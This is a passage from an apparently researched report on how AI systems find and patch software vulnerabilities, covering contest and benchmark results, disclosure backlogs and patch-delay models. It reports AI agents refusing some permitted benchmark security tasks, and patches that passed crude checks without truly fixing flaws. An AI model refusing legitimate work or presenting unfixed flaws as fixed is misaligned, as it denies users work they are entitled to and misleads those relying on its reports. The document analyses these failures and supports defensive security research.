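(The total of 59 is implied by DARPA's percentages. DARPA's announcement calls the 68% in the final a share of the flaws found, but 43 is 68% of all 63.)

Finding improved more than fixing. The systems more than doubled the share of planted flaws they found, while the share of found flaws they patched rose by only about a fifth. But the two rounds used different flaws and rules, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The totals also overstate how well any single system did. Team Atlanta, the winning group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, submitted 43 valid proofs and 31 correct patches.

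The systems did worse on flaws that nobody had planted. A later count in *SoK* lists 25 real flaws found in the final, of which the teams patched 12 (48%). The planted flaws may have been easier to repair, since Claude Code and MultiRetrieval could each correctly patch about half of them. Both agents and all seven teams failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. These give a repair agent little information because the program hangs instead of crashing at a particular line.

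DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task and an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,400 successful tasks at $152 each. That is far more than the number of flaws, so the average probably counts many results for the same flaw. One team submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or roughly $3,300 for each correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

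### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

Fuzzing alone could find 30 of the 40 planted C flaws but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. Most teams therefore had language models write short programs that produced suitable inputs. If a file must contain compressed data, for instance, random changes almost always break the compression, but a model can read the code and write a script that compresses the data properly. Five systems passed the models' inputs, including failed ones, to the fuzzers as starting points. Three also passed information from the fuzzers to the models, such as which parts of the code the fuzzers had not reached.

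Together the teams found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed in the researchers' tests. Fifteen of these were in tasks that showed the system a recent change, so the models did best when the task indicated roughly where to look. Team Atlanta concluded that traditional tools remained essential alongside AI but needed a lot of adaptation.

For repair, Team Atlanta ran eight different agents and stopped when one produced a patch that passed the checks. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, divided the work into small steps and avoided the most advanced reasoning models. It came second, and 19 of its 24 patches were correct, nearly the same share as Team Atlanta's 31 of 37. That is encouraging for a defender with a weaker model, but the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Several broke down, possibly because Wireshark filled their disks. The contest also provides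 little evidence about open-weight models, since only one team used an open-weight model that it had fine-tuned.

### Repair since the final

*Prism* (2026) describes a newer system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a success rate at least 27 percentage points higher than that of any system it was compared with. In 21 cases, the crash report did not include the code that needed changing, and Prism fixed 13 of these. The contest systems relied heavily on crash reports, so this is progress on one of their weaknesses. General coding agents have also become much quicker, and Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) says that they can often produce a patch in seconds. Georgia Tech (2026) describes work to make the contest systems usable by ordinary software projects.

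However, high scores on known flaws can be misleading. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on a test of the same name, which Shen, Li and colleagues published in September 2026. When the only check was whether the proof of concept still worked, agents appeared to fix 1.83 times as many flaws as they actually had. About one fix in four was a memorised copy of the developers' published patch, so it may not show that the model could repair a newly discovered flaw.

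AI companies have built similar repair loops into their own agents. Google's Big Sleep mainly finds flaws, including a memory flaw in SQLite in November 2024 (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*). CodeMender, a separate agent from Google DeepMind, writes repairs. When the company announced CodeMender in October 2025, it said the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, all reviewed by people first. OpenAI announced Aardvark, later renamed Codex Security, the same month. OpenAI said Aardvark had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, but that figure doesn't measure how well it repairs them. CodeMender's 72 fixes show that maintainers will accept patches from an AI, though Mozilla needed 423 fixes for Firefox in April 2026 alone.

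### Finding and fixing the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defence on 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies had paid people $10 to $30,485 for reporting each flaw. In the detection task, an agent got the code and had to find a flaw and write a working exploit. In the exploit task, it also got details of a particular flaw. In the patch task, it got those details and had to repair the code without breaking the tests. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task, and the table shows six of them.

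| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

Repair scores were far higher than detection scores, but the patching agent did not have to search for the flaw. Comparing repair with exploitation is fairer because both start from a description of the flaw. The three commercial coding agents were better at repair than exploitation, while the simple agents were about equally good at both. OpenAI's Codex agents refused some tasks on safety grounds, 14% of the time with o3 and 11% with o4-mini. This may have lowered their attack scores and made their skills look more tilted towards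 defence than they were.

The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, mattered more for repair than the model did. o3 patched 35% of the flaws when run in a simple agent and 90% when run in Codex CLI, which has tools for reading and editing files. With Codex CLI, the smaller o4-mini matched o3 on repair at less than half the token cost, though it found fewer than half as many flaws. A defender with a weaker model may therefore be at much less of a disadvantage in repair than in search.

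The patch scores are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could pass their tests and still break other code or leave part of the flaw unfixed. If their tests inflated scores as much as the crude check in PatchBench did, the top score of 90% would fall to about 49%, below the best exploit score. Their tests were stricter than that check because they also tested whether the software still worked, but Claude Code's 20 wrong patches passed automatic checks that did the same.

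*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller lead for repair on real flaws in C and C++ programs. The best agents patched 34% of the flaws and wrote a working proof of concept for 18%.

All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier. Finding has improved greatly since then, as the searches of Firefox and Windows show. Scores for fixing can't have improved as much on a test like BountyBench, where the best agents had already reached 90%, so the gap between finding and fixing scores has almost certainly narrowed. The change in the share of truly correct patches is less clear, because that share was only around half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had plenty of room to rise. Measuring it would require running several generations of models on the same new flaws and having experts read the patches.

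### Contests between attacking and defending agents

Repairing a system while someone attacks it is harder. *Cybersecurity AI* reports 23 contests in which agents had to protect their own machines and break into their opponents'. The defending agents patched a flaw 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. Mayoral-Vilches cites this work as evidence that defending agents "out-patch attackers".

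The defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success. Defenders succeeded 23.9% of the time when the patched service also had to keep running, and 15.2% when they also had to keep out every intruder. With so few contests, neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. Defenders who failed the strictest test did not necessarily suffer a break-in, since the attackers failed more than 70% of the time. Both sides had agents of similar ability, so the contests do not show how a weaker defender would do.

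### What a weaker model can do with a precise report

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) tested 14 older models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.3, under much harsher conditions. For each flaw, the model got a single Java function and one attempt to repair it, with no tools or tests. It was told that the function contained a vulnerability, but not what the vulnerability was. The test set had 15 real flaws and 41 artificial ones, which another model had made by altering the repaired code so that the original flaw came back in a slightly different form. A patch counted as successful if the program compiled and passed the tests for that flaw.

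The models fixed 8 of the 15 real flaws (53%) but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%), counting a flaw as fixed if at least one model fixed it. One possible reason is that the models remembered the published fixes. All 14 models repaired a flaw in an encryption library with the same two changes that its developers had made. But part of the difference comes from how the researchers built the set. Seventeen of the artificial flaws were versions of two real ones, and no model fixed those two or any of their versions. Without these 19 flaws, the models fixed 8 of 13 real flaws (62%) and 10 of 24 artificial ones (42%).

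These models did well when a repair needed a change in one place, and badly when it needed several connected changes. Fixing a flaw in the image toolkit Apache Batik required turning on a security setting and upgrading to a newer version of the library. Most models changed the setting, but none did both. They saw only one function, so they could hardly have been expected to. A modern agent can open the other files, which is one reason BountyBench's scores are so much higher.

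Mixing models helped much less here than it does in searching. Of the 56 flaws, only two were fixed by exactly one model. The two best models, both open-weight, fixed 14 flaws each, and all 14 models together fixed 18. By contrast, Team Atlanta argues in its account of the final that the randomness in models' answers is useful for repair, because one agent may succeed where another fails. Both could be right, since older models with one attempt and no feedback may all manage only the same easy repairs, while agents that can test their changes have more chance to try different fixes.

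A precise report helps most when it names the cause. One vulnerability from BountyBench let a user of the AI platform Lunary delete another organisation's projects. An agent fixed it by adding a condition to a single database command, so that the command deleted a project only if the user's organisation owned it. A weak model can do this once somebody has explained the problem. If the report contains only a crash, the repairer must also find the cause. Team Atlanta's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* describes models that did identify the root cause but still wrote a wrong patch.

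Repair errors also compound search errors. Suppose a defender's AI finds 80% of the flaws an attacker will find and repairs 60% of those correctly. It then removes 48% of the flaws the attacker will find. Finding all of them would raise this to 60%, but repairing 90% correctly instead of 60% would raise it to 72%. A defender with limited access to a strong model might therefore benefit from using some of it to check patches.

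### Whether a stronger attacker can get around the patch

A patch that removes a flaw's cause stops even the strongest attacker from exploiting it, and a weaker model can sometimes fix a whole group of flaws this way. The encryption tool shadowsocks had five planted overflows in one large function. Three teams patched some they had not managed to trigger, because their systems recognised the repeated mistake and repaired every instance.

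When a patch leaves the cause of a vulnerability in place, a stronger attacker has a big advantage. The attacker can see from the update which function the maintainers changed and search there for another way to exploit the flaw, while the maintainers may believe they have fixed it.

People leave such gaps too. Mayoral-Vilches reports that agents tested on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws, found 18 incomplete past patches. Those agents solved only about a fifth of the set, so an attacker doesn't need a very capable model to find a way around a bad patch. Before releasing a patch, the defender can fuzz the code around it and ask a different model to defeat it. Shellphish, the team that fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes, submitted 11 patches in the final, all of them correct. But it also discarded doubtful patches and submitted far fewer than Team Atlanta, so fuzzing may not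 be the main reason for its accuracy.

The AI Cyber Challenge tested patches only against inputs that the seven teams had already found, and none of the teams tried to defeat a rival's patch. *SoK* suggests that future contests could let teams do this. A contest in which the attackers had a stronger model than the defenders would show how often a weaker model's patches hold.

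## From a confirmed flaw to a protected system

A correct patch protects nobody until people install it. In the Lantern example, the maintainers had a patch ten days after the security team found the caption flaw, but the hospital took another 54 days to install it. Before anyone could write the patch, somebody had to read the report and decide it deserved attention. AI has made such reports much easier to produce, but people still do most of the work that follows.

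Project Glasswing provides the fullest public record of that work. Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos, and it also searched widely used open-source software itself and reported what it found. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which were as follows on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
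| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it, so the first figure is not a count of vulnerabilities. The stages also overlap, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, and these may include false alarms.

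Most of the backlog is at the first step, where the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. In October, Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The firms judged 94% of what they reviewed to be real, but the share of useful reports is probably lower. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, so 28% of the entries gave maintainers nothing new to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

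The next backlog is with the maintainers, who receive reports of flaws faster than they patch them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, according to figures posted to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 23 weeks, maintainers received about 149 more reports and patched about 23 flaws a week. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

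These figures may understate the repairs, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about. Its dashboard lists 733 public advisories but only 629 patches, even though maintainers normally publish an advisory when they have a fix. The ledger, however, marks only 217 flaws as fixed, up from the 202 VulnCheck counted in September. The ledger may be slower to record fixes, but a threefold difference makes the exact repair rate hard to trust.

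In May, serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks to patch on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. That average can include only the flaws that already had a patch, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported at the time, so flaws that take six months to repair could not yet appear in it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

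In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of patches, complaining that something about the data was "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details. The later totals suggest that the number was low simply because too few people were available to check findings and repair code. Even in May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws.

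Open-source software accounts for only a small part of Glasswing's finds. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, compared with about 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. These are counts of vulnerabilities found, not fixed. Companies with paid security staff may well fix flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in April, two-thirds as many as all the maintainers on Anthropic's dashboard fixed in seven months.

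### Checking reports before sending them

In November 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, published the results of a scan designed to spare maintainers from sorting the findings themselves. Their system, codenamed MDASH, uses more than 100 AI agents, each looking for one kind of flaw. A second group of agents weighs the evidence for and against each suspected flaw, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*.

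Volný reports that the system searched six open-source projects and produced 9,791 candidate flaws. After software and people removed duplicates and false alarms, the maintainers received 99 reports, each with a suggested fix. They had fixed 55 of the flaws by 15 November. In the GitHub blog post *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) present this as a better way to report what AI finds.

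Much of the sorting still required experts. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the flaws and worked out repairs, spending about two days on each project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, says reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, reading all 9,791 candidates would have taken the maintainers 4,900 to 9,800 hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports.

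Maintainers fixed 56% of the flaws in this scan and 12% of those in Glasswing, but the comparison is rough because the six projects had all received money from a GitHub security fund and took part in the trial, whereas Anthropic wrote to hundreds of projects, many of which had not acknowledged its reports. Still, it makes sense that maintainers with little time would fix more flaws if someone had already checked them and proposed a change. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

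curl's maintainers ran out of that time. They had already ended their bug bounty because of the number of low-quality reports, as ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* describes. Stenberg then announced that the project would accept no security reports in July 2026, because the maintainers needed a rest after months of unusually heavy work. They started accepting reports again on 3 August. Somebody who found a real flaw on 1 July would have had to wait about a month to report it in the usual way, while attackers were free to keep searching.

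### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how a backlog like this builds up. Suppose Lantern's maintainers can repair ten flaws a week on average, and eight a week arrive at random. If repair times also vary at random, the standard formula is

average time from report to repair = 1 / (repair rate − arrival rate)

With these numbers, the average is half a week. It rises to one week if nine flaws arrive each week, and to two weeks if 9.5 do. At ten or more, the backlog keeps growing. A team that is almost fully occupied can therefore fall far behind after a small increase in reports.

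Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds a pool of hidden flaws that nobody has found yet. Programmers add flaws to the pool, and searchers move a certain share of them into the repair queue each week. Better AI multiplies that share by a factor *k*, so

growth of the backlog = *k* × share found × hidden flaws × fraction worth fixing − repairs

Suppose Lantern has 200 hidden flaws, all worth fixing. Its programmers add two a week, searchers find 1% of the hidden flaws a week, and the maintainers can repair four a week. Searchers therefore find two flaws a week, and the maintainers keep up easily. Then a new AI makes searching ten times as effective, so searchers start finding 20 flaws a week. The backlog peaks at about 116 flaws after 22 weeks and clears after about 90. By then only about 20 hidden flaws remain, and searchers are again finding two a week, because that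 is how many the programmers add.

The flood of reports is temporary if maintainers can repair flaws faster than programmers create them. Otherwise, the backlog will keep growing no matter how much searching improves.

Faghani concludes that faster discovery alone can increase risk. He simulated 260 connected computer systems and found that attackers compromised more of them as *k* rose from 1 to 10. His model partly assumes this result, because in it only flaws in the repair queue make a system easier to attack. A strong attacker could find hidden flaws too. In the Lantern example, the total number of hidden and queued flaws falls by two every week, from 200 at the start to 156 when the backlog is longest, so the program is getting safer even as the queue grows.

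A known flaw can still be more dangerous than a hidden one. The person who reported it may publish the details before the maintainers have a patch. Each released patch also alerts attackers to the flaw on machines that don't have it yet, which was Rescorla's worry in 2004. And overloaded maintainers may sort reports badly. Faghani represents the quality of their sorting as

*Q* = 1 / (1 + *g* × (*L* − 1))

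where *L* is the number of reports divided by the number the team can handle, and *g* is how badly overload affects it. The formula applies when *L* is above one. If *g* is 1, a team with twice as many reports as it can handle sorts them half as well, and a severe flaw may wait behind trivial ones.

Faghani's simulation compared remedies with *k* at 8, in a network where a few systems connect to many others. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Faghani writes in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in this comparison faster repair left the lower score. Faghani invented the simulation's inputs and treats the results as qualitative, so neither conclusion is strong evidence about a real network.

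Real repair times vary much more than the simple queue assumes. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, studied over 4,000 flaws that Google's fuzzing service had found in open-source projects. A few stayed open for an extremely long time, so the average is a poor guide to the worst cases. Backlogs also lasted long after the bursts of reports that caused them.

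In a simulation based on this data, Yun and colleagues used a learning algorithm to decide how much repair work to do at each moment. The algorithm reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger overall budget. This suggests that many flaws stay open because maintainers can't do more work when reports surge. But volunteers can't easily save up free time for a busy month, and curl's maintainers had to stop during one.

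### When both sides double their capability

Yun and colleagues also found that attackers can succeed more often even if AI improves attack and defence equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a worked example that calculates how many times attackers can expect to exploit a flaw before a patch removes it.

In their model, a flaw attracts attackers, some of whom arrive independently at a rate *λ*₀. Each attacker present draws in others at a rate *λ*, perhaps by sharing or selling what they know, and leaves at a rate *θ* after exploiting the flaw. The expected number of attackers present grows roughly as e^(*κt*), where *κ* = *λ* − *θ*.

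Meanwhile, defenders find each flaw at rate *δ*, so the chance that they still haven't found it after time *t* is e^(−*δt*). Once found, the flaw joins a repair queue, where flaws arrive at rate *γ* and the team can patch them at rate *μ*. The chance that it is still in the queue after time *t* is e^(−(*μ*−*γ*)*t*). The average number of exploits is finite only if both chances shrink faster than the crowd of attackers grows, so the crowd's growth rate *κ* must be smaller than both *δ* and *μ* − *γ*. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open longest attract so many attackers that the average is infinite, even though most flaws are exploited only a few times.

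The example starts with a defender who is just fast enough, and then doubles the capability of both sides.

| | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, *λ* − *θ* | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders, *δ* | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patching, *μ* − *γ* | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | infinite |

At first, attacker growth of 0.15 is slower than both discovery and patching, and patching is slower than discovery. After the doubling, patching is six times as fast, but discovery is only twice as fast and falls behind attacker growth, which is now 0.55. To keep up with attackers who had doubled their capability, this defender would have to improve its own by a factor of more than 2.2.

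Cosandal and colleagues assumed all of these values, including 0.40 for *λ*₀, rather than estimating them from real attacks. The result depends especially on their holding *θ* and *γ* fixed while doubling *λ*, *λ*₀, *δ* and *μ*. Since the 0.25 subtracted from *λ* stays the same, doubling *λ* more than triples attacker growth. If AI also doubled *θ*, so that attackers finished and left twice as quickly, attacker growth would be 0.30 and the expected number of exploits would be 6.6, far fewer than before either side improved. If every rate doubled, including the arrival of new flaws, the expected number would be 34 again, because everything would happen twice as fast.

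The defender could also move effort from patching to discovery. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, when *μ* + *δ* is fixed, the defender does best when *δ* equals *μ* − *γ*. After the doubling, this means moving 0.35 from patching to discovery, which makes both equal to 0.85. By their formula, attackers would then exploit each flaw 3.8 times on average instead of infinitely often. This assumes that the people and computers that write patches can search for flaws just as well, which is doubtful.

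The infinite average also depends on the number of attackers being able to grow without limit. In a second version of Cosandal and colleagues' model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. The example is therefore weak evidence that AI favours attackers, but it shows why a defender should know which step is slowest before spending money on a better AI model. For open-source projects in 2026, that step seems to be repair, since reports are arriving much faster than maintainers can deal with them. Cosandal and colleagues' model doesn't cover that situation, because it requires *μ* to be larger than *γ*.

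### What a published fix gives away

An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to narrow the search to a few lines. Fort and Semgrep gave weaker models much the same help by showing them only the faulty function, which let them do so well. An attacker therefore doesn't need the strongest AI to exploit an N-day. Even a defender with a better model than every attacker can lose data through a flaw it has patched if its users haven't installed the patch.

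In open-source projects, a fix may be publicly visible before users can install it. Of the 55 fixes from the Microsoft and GitHub scan, only 14 had reached released versions by 15 November, according to 商傳媒. If the other 41 were already in the projects' public code, attackers could read them before most users could install them. Maintainers have reasons to wait before releasing fixes. For example, Netty's maintainers fixed 12 known vulnerabilities in one release in May 2026, so users had to test only one update.

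There is little good evidence on how quickly attackers turn a fix into an exploit. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. An attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write, test and run exploits. The first break-in came in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Cosandal and colleagues do not say whether the four hours began when the fix came out or when the attacker started work. The campaign also attracted attention because it was so fast, so it is a poor guide to the typical case.

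Attackers still ignore most flaws. Garrity says they are exploiting almost none of those found through Glasswing, and Google put the share of all flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 at about 0.2%. Attackers will therefore probably not exploit any particular unpatched flaw, but if they do choose it, the defender may have only hours to act.

Once a patch is public, attackers who work faster can lengthen the exposure window only up to a point. Faghani writes the window as

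exposure = time to repair and install − time to develop an exploit

or zero if the exploit takes longer. The hospital installed the Lantern patch 41 days after its release. If attackers needed 20 days to write an exploit, the hospital would be exposed for 21 days. If AI cut those 20 days to four hours, it would be exposed for almost 41 days, and even instant exploits would add only four hours to that. From then on, the hospital can reduce the window only by installing patches faster.

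In October 2026, somebody tried to exploit the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell four days before the patch came out. Installing patches faster would not have been enough, because website owners had no official fix to install until then. To make one available before the attempt, defenders would have had to find the flaws earlier or release the patch sooner. Once the patch was out, owners who delayed installing it were at risk because attackers could read it too.

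### Organisations that update slowly

Owners often delay for months or years. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by IBM and Red Hat, which cites an average of 54.81 days for organisations to fix high- and critical-severity flaws in their applications and the interfaces between them. For flaws in third-party code such as Lantern, the report cites a half-life of 358 days, meaning that half were still there almost a year later. If organisations removed the same share of the remaining flaws each day, 84% would remain after 90 days and about a quarter after two years.

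*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports a government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The paper argues that updating slowly may have been a sensible choice while attacks needed scarce human experts. Criminals had more easy targets than they could use, so a small firm could neglect its updates and probably get away with it. If AI made attacks cheaper, that choice would become a mistake before firms had learned this from experience.

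Installing a patch can also take a lot of work. An organisation has to find every program that contains the faulty code, including copies inside products it bought, and check that the new version doesn't break anything. IBM and Red Hat considered a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that helps Java programs exchange data. They assumed that 285,000 applications would need the fix and that each organisation would handle its own. They estimated that this would take 5.7 million hours of work and cost $712.5 million, or about 20 hours and $2,500 per application.

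### Ways to shorten the delays

Automatic updates shorten the longest delay, because nobody has to remember or decide to install the patch. They work less well for code inside other products. If the hospital's image viewer contains a copy of Lantern, the viewer's maker has to release an update too. Automatic updates can also install malicious code. In December 2024, attackers broke into the system that builds Ultralytics, a Python package for analysing images, and put malicious code into four releases. Computers that installed every new version immediately would have installed it too. Updating a few machines first and the rest a day or two later would catch some bad releases and still be far faster than the hospital's 41 days.

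Shorter embargoes leave less time for the steps before a patch is released. An embargo is the period in which whoever found a flaw keeps it secret so that the maintainers can repair it. Anthropic explained in May that the usual limit has been 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before it publishes the full technical details.

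Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. AI helps maintainers write fixes faster, and different models increasingly find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users less than it did. The second reason is stronger, because if an attacker will probably find a flaw within a month anyway, keeping it secret for three months mostly leaves users unaware of the danger. But in the research that IBM and Red Hat cite, organisations took almost 55 days on average to fix serious flaws, and some of Anthropic's own reports of serious flaws have already passed the 90-day limit. A deadline can make maintainers reorder their work, but they still have the same number of hours to do it. If the patch isn't ready after 30 days, publication helps attackers who hadn't already found the flaw.

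Anthropic makes some allowances for this. It will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Before sending maintainers a large batch of reports, it will ask what rate they can handle. Its deadlines also don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. These exceptions make the policy more reasonable, but they mean the hardest flaws to repair may stay secret the longest.

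Paying maintainers would directly address the shortage of hours. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, half of the respondents said they received too little money or none, and 60% had quit or considered quitting. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to carry out important security and maintenance practices, although better-run projects may also find it easier to attract money. OpenSSF (2026) announced that seven companies gave $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers also needed help with sorting reports. IBM and Red Hat's estimate of the cost of installing patches for the JAXB flaw alone is 57 times the $12.5 million.

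AI review can reduce the number of reports that people have to read. HackenProof, which runs bug bounties for cryptocurrency projects, said in October that AI was sorting 70% of its reports without human help (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). It was receiving about 6,100 reports a month, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. That leaves about 1,800 a month for people, fewer than the total of about 2,500 it received that December. But these figures don't show how many real flaws the AI discarded. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, models rejected hundreds of their own correct findings, and if a bug bounty's AI does the same, the people running it may never notice.

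Some projects have made it more expensive to send a bad report. Since October, the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, have required researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they submit for a reward. This should stop people from sending thousands of unchecked AI-generated reports. It also penalises honest researchers whose reports turn out to be duplicates, and duplicates will become more common if good models find the same flaws.

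AI review and ready-made fixes look like the best of these remedies for the backlog of reports, because the Microsoft and GitHub scan reduced the work for maintainers without requiring them to hurry. Automatic updates would probably protect more people, since measured delays are longer after release than before it. Shorter embargoes are worthwhile only once maintainers have enough help to meet them.

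### Which delays a better model shortens

A better defensive model can find a flaw sooner, show that it is real, recognise duplicate reports, draft a patch and run the tests. It can also help an organisation find which of its programs contain the faulty code. It can't make a tired volunteer available to approve the change, or persuade several companies to agree on a new version of an internet standard. It also can't install an update on a device whose maker provided no way to update it, or choose when a hospital can safely restart a machine that doctors are using.

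Lantern's 104-day exposure window shows roughly how much each kind of improvement would help. The defenders found the flaw 40 days after the attacker's AI became able to, and took another ten to report it and write the patch. The maintainers then took 13 days to release the patch, and the hospital took 41 to install it. If the defenders had a model as good as the attacker's, found the flaw on the first day and had a tested patch on the next, the window would still be 55 days. If they kept their weaker model, but the maintainers released the patch after a day and the hospital installed it within a week, the window would be 58 days. With both improvements, it would be nine days.

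## What early access to the stronger model gives defenders

The hospital could also have avoided its 104-day exposure window if the company that makes the stronger model had let the security team use it before attackers got it on 1 December 2025. During this head start, the capability lag would have favoured the defenders. Reporting the caption flaw and then writing, releasing and installing the fix takes 64 days. To finish by 1 December, the team would have needed the model by 28 September if it found the flaw on the first day, or by 7 September if the search took three weeks.

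### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders what it called "a head start". It announced the project on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 organisations that it did not name. Members could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic said such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was worried about large-scale AI-driven attacks in 2026.

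According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), Anthropic promised credits worth up to $100 million for using the model, and another $4 million for groups that work on open-source security. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the project. On 2 June, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, again without naming them.

Mythos's lead over public models depended on the test. On ExploitBench, a US government test of writing exploits, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. On an academic test with 898 real flaws, Mythos wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing's launch, so a model about three-quarters as successful as Mythos on the academic test was available almost immediately.

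OpenAI relied more on limiting what its public models would do. According to Mosk, both companies restrict high-risk security work in the public versions of their models and offer less restricted versions to vetted security professionals. Vetted access can give defenders an advantage for as long as the restrictions hold, whereas a head start ends once attackers have an equally capable model.

### What the firms with access disclosed

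Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public vulnerability records to test whether Glasswing made a difference. He collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appeared only in China's national database. He then compared 13 firms that had early access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join Glasswing because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

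The comparison covers six months before the launch and six months after. It estimates how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did, after allowing for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected everyone in a given month:

log(1 + disclosures) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × (1 if the firm has access, otherwise 0)

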